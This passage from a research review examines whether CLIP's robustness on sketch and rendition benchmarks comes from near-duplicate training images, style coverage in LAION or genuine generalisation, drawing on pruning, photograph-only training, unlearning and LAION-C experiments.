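s(t, D) = the highest cosine similarity between t and any picture in D

The similarity gap is the full list of these values, one for each test image. A LAION picture x has to go if, for any test image t,

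similarity(t, x) > s(t, ImageNet)

Here is a toy example with invented numbers. The benchmark has three sketches, and the first row gives each one's nearest neighbour in ImageNet.

| Picture | Goldfish sketch | Dragonfly sketch | Guitar sketch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest ImageNet picture | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.55 | |
| LAION: another goldfish sketch | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Remove |
| LAION: photograph of a goldfish | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 | Keep |
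| LAION: engraving of a dragonfly | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.25 | Keep |
| LAION: line drawing of a violin | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | Remove |

The method removes the violin drawing, even though it shows a different instrument, because its similarity to the guitar sketch is 0.60, above ImageNet's 0.55. It keeps the dragonfly engraving at 0.69 because ImageNet already has a picture at 0.70. The limit depends on the test image, so the method can keep a picture that one fixed threshold would remove.

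Pruning can only lower LAION's similarity to the sketches. If LAION had no picture as close to the dragonfly sketch as ImageNet's closest, which scored 0.70, it would still be less similar to that sketch than ImageNet is. To make the two match exactly, the researchers added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION-200M, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

### What retraining showed

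They made one pruned corpus for each of six benchmarks and a seventh corpus that met the limits for all six, then trained a CLIP model from scratch on each corpus.

| Benchmark | Pictures removed for it | Accuracy before | After pruning for this benchmark | After pruning for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
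| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

The combined pruning removed 12.4 million pictures, about 6% of the corpus. Only the drops on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are clearly larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. The ObjectNet score ranged from 44.1% to 45.3% after pruning for other benchmarks, so a change of less than a point means little. A repeat without the added ImageNet pictures gave similar drops, 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.4 on ImageNet-R.

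Unlike the correlation, retraining rules out differences in difficulty between sketches as an explanation. It also measures how similar pictures affect test images that have no copy in the training data, an effect missed by splitting the test set into overlap and clean subsets.

The researchers conclude that high similarity is not the main reason for CLIP's performance. The pruned model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, where the trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts a score of roughly 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy. The gap between the actual and predicted scores is the model's effective robustness. Removing the highly similar images reduced it by about 15%, from about 36 points to about 31.

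### What the pruned corpus still contained

The 31 points don't yet show that CLIP can recognise drawings without having trained on drawings.

The researchers used a CLIP model to decide which pictures were similar, which is a weakness because OpenAI had found CLIP's embeddings unreliable for finding copies. They compared their measure with that of a larger CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and the two agreed well for nearest neighbours in ImageNet, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the benchmark. But two CLIP models could easily share a fault, and the comparison didn't cover neighbours in LAION. The researchers say they can't guarantee they removed every highly similar picture. If they missed some, 5.4 points is an underestimate.

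The similarity gap is also based only on the nearest picture. After pruning, LAION's nearest neighbour to each sketch was no closer than ImageNet's, but LAION had far more pictures almost that close. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION had 8.9 million pictures whose similarity was more than 90% of the limit, 68 times as many as ImageNet's 131,000. The researchers expected this large and varied group to contribute much of CLIP's performance.

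Most importantly, many sketches stayed in the corpus. For a test sketch of a dog, the method removed the most similar dog sketches but left sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP may have combined what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about sketches from other drawings. The researchers raised this possibility but did not resolve it. They also did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style, because that would require a reliable way to find every sketch in the corpus.

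### Training on photographs alone

The same group built such a tool a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training on copies of the test images from training on other pictures in the same style, which it calls "domain contamination". A domain is a group of pictures that share a style. The experiment removes a whole style from the training data instead of the nearest neighbours of particular test images.

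One annotator sorted 19,000 LAION pictures into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mostly by texture. A picture with fine natural texture counted as a photograph even if it had a watermark, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A picture of a tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

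The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on all of LAION-200M. They made the classifiers strict enough that 98% of the pictures accepted as photographs or as renditions were classified correctly on a validation set. At that setting, the photograph classifier accepted only 41% of the real photographs, but LAION is so large that enough remained. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

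The classifiers also showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruning study's corpus after it was pruned for all six benchmarks. That is about 12 million pictures, or three quarters of the clear renditions in LAION-200M.

For the main test, the researchers trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and on three other sets of the same size. Two were copies of LAION-Natural with photographs replaced by renditions, 13 million in one and 16 million in the other. The third was a random sample of LAION-200M. The researchers also removed misplaced pictures from the benchmarks, such as ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned benchmarks, which include several from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles.

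| Training set | Photograph benchmarks | Rendition benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The size of the training set can't explain the drop, because all four sets were equally large. The loss of ambiguous pictures can't explain it either, because the two swapped sets also lacked them and did as well as the random sample. The researchers repeated the comparison between photographs and random samples at several sizes from 4 to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on a random sample on most rendition benchmarks.

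Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the photograph-trained model was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, its robustness fell most of the way back to the trend for ImageNet-trained models.

The researchers describe this as a direct challenge to their earlier paper, and write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles. But the two experiments are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because the first removed the drawings most like the test sketches, while the second removed nearly all drawings. Together they suggest that CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not ones very similar to the test images.

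"Illusion" also seems too strong a word for a model that gets 17.8% of renditions right, when guessing among hundreds of classes would get well under 1%. A model that started from a larger set of photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

The researchers didn't control which objects appear in each set, so adding renditions might have helped partly by adding pictures of particular classes. The strict classifier was right about 95% of the time on a separate test set, so LAION-Natural may still contain some renditions, and a set without any could give a lower score. The largest training set was about a seventh the size of the original CLIP's. The ratio stayed steady from 4 to 57 million images, so a sudden change at 400 million is unlikely, but nobody has tested that.

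### How much do sketches of other objects help?

A smaller experiment tested whether CLIP can combine known objects with a known style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs and added pictures from DomainNet in controlled mixtures. They then tested how well each model recognised sketches of the same set of objects.

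| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The first and last rows differ by 24.8 points. The other styles accounted for 10.6 of these, sketches of other objects for another 6.8, and sketches of the tested objects for the last 7.4. A model can therefore get about 70% of the benefit without training on any sketches of the tested objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy fell so little in the pruning study, though they note that other causes are possible.

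The mixture that gave 36.9% accuracy included extra sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test. When the extra sketches showed possible answers instead, accuracy was only 28.1%, lower than for the model with no sketches. This is probably because the model learned to associate the sketch style with the objects it had seen sketched, and then chose those answers for any sketch.

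Some styles hardly transfer at all. DomainNet's "quickdraw" pictures are crude doodles made of a few lines. One model classified 50.7% of them correctly when its training data included doodles of the same objects, but only 1.7% when the training data showed those objects only in several other styles. These models were trained on between about 0.5 and 10 million pictures, so the exact percentages may not hold for models trained on LAION.

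### Making a trained model forget a style

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove styles from an already trained CLIP model. They trained it further so that its internal features for DomainNet pictures became indistinguishable from those for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its general abilities. A control model received only the training on captioned pictures.

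The control classified 57.2% of DomainNet's sketches correctly, and the model that had "forgotten" DomainNet classified 45.5% correctly. But the second model also lost 7 points on DomainNet's photographs, and it scored only 0.8 points below the control on ImageNet-Sketch. It seems to have forgotten DomainNet more than sketches in general, which makes this method a poor substitute for training a model without sketches.

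Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The fine-tuned model did worse the more a dataset differed from ImageNet, and they argue that current tests may overestimate robustness. They measured each dataset's difference from ImageNet, not from CLIP's training data, so the result doesn't show how much overlap or familiar styles helped.

### A benchmark designed to be unlike the web

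Instead of removing familiar pictures from the training data, a benchmark can use pictures that are unlikely to be there. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for this purpose, after finding that the distortions in ImageNet-C are common in LAION. They took ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, such as bird and boat, and applied six artificial distortions at five strengths each:

- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small tiles, each of which is another picture of about the right colour.
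- Stickers scatters small patches of other pictures over it.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short, bent lines.
- Glitched shifts strips of it sideways and separates the colours.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Nineteen students also took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Random guessing would get about 6% right.

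| Model or observer | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model tested | 67.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14), fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.8% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| ViT-B/16 trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 47.1% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% |
| LAION-trained CLIP (ViT-B/32), fine-tuned on ImageNet | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |

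The best models beat the best human on distortions the models had probably never seen in training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become better at handling unexpected pictures and haven't just learned the distortions in the old tests. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to people. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and a model that still answers correctly is probably using the background.

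LAION-C gives weaker support to the idea that robustness comes from web data. The ViT-B/16 in the table, trained on the curated ImageNet-21k, beat a LAION-trained CLIP model by almost 11 points. The two models also differ in other ways, including how finely they divide an image, so this doesn't show that curated data is better. But a model evidently doesn't need a web crawl to score high on LAION-C, and the size of the very large models at the top may explain their scores as much as their training data does.

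To measure how much familiarity with the distortions helps, the researchers also fine-tuned a LAION-trained CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed at about 99%. A model could therefore gain about 30 points on a robustness benchmark without training on any of the benchmark's test images. LAION-C has been public since 2025, and it will remain a good test only as long as training sets don't include its distortions.

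The originals are also ImageNet validation photographs, some of which are in LAION. The distortions hide most of the detail a model could have memorised, but training on copies of the originals might still help a little with the mildest distortions.

*OODBench* (2026) extends the search for harder tests to large models that answer questions about pictures. It uses the scores of existing models to pick out unusual pictures, and all the models tested do significantly worse on its OOD-H set than on ordinary pictures. Like ImageNet-A, it shows that models fail on pictures chosen for being difficult, but those pictures may still resemble the training data, since a picture can be difficult because the object is small or half hidden.

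### Three explanations of CLIP's robustness

Researchers have explained CLIP's results on the ImageNet variants in three main ways, and each fits some of these experiments better than others.

The pruning study argued that CLIP uses its large and varied training data to learn features that generalise. This explains why the pruned model kept most of its effective robustness. It also fits ObjectNet, where CLIP leads by 7 points although no test image has a near-duplicate in LAION. But if the features carried over to any style, training on photographs alone should have been nearly sufficient for renditions, and it wasn't.

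The second explanation is that CLIP does well because its training data covers the styles in the tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reaches this conclusion, which accounts for the fall from about 40% to 18% on renditions. It also explains why CLIP's largest leads are on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the benchmarks least like ImageNet's training photographs. Similarly, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models on reworded versions of some test questions could also raise their scores on the benchmark's other questions, but mostly not on related benchmarks.

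Coverage doesn't explain everything either. Kempf's models recognised many more sketches after training on clip art and paintings but no sketches. Wang and colleagues also found that CLIP's effective robustness on artificially altered pictures, including those in ImageNet-C, was roughly comparable to that of ImageNet-trained models. If coverage were enough, CLIP should have an advantage on blurred and noisy pictures, because they are common on the web.

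Wang and colleagues proposed the third explanation, that CLIP's robustness on unaltered pictures is due "at least in part" to overlap. Overlap probably does explain a small part of it. If overlap means only copies, it explains at most 1.6 of the 21.8 points by which the LAION-trained model leads on ImageNet-Sketch. If it also includes highly similar pictures, it explains the 5.4 points lost in the pruning study. It can't explain the lead on ObjectNet, or the 31 points of effective robustness that remained on the sketches.

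For renditions, coverage fits the results best, if it includes recognising a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. There is much less evidence for unusual photographs. LAION-Natural has no drawings, but it probably has plenty of photographs taken from odd angles or in cluttered rooms, so the model's robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A could also come from coverage. Testing this would require removing those photographs too, and the pruning study expresses doubt that the pictures in a benchmark like ImageNet-A form a group clearly separable from the rest.
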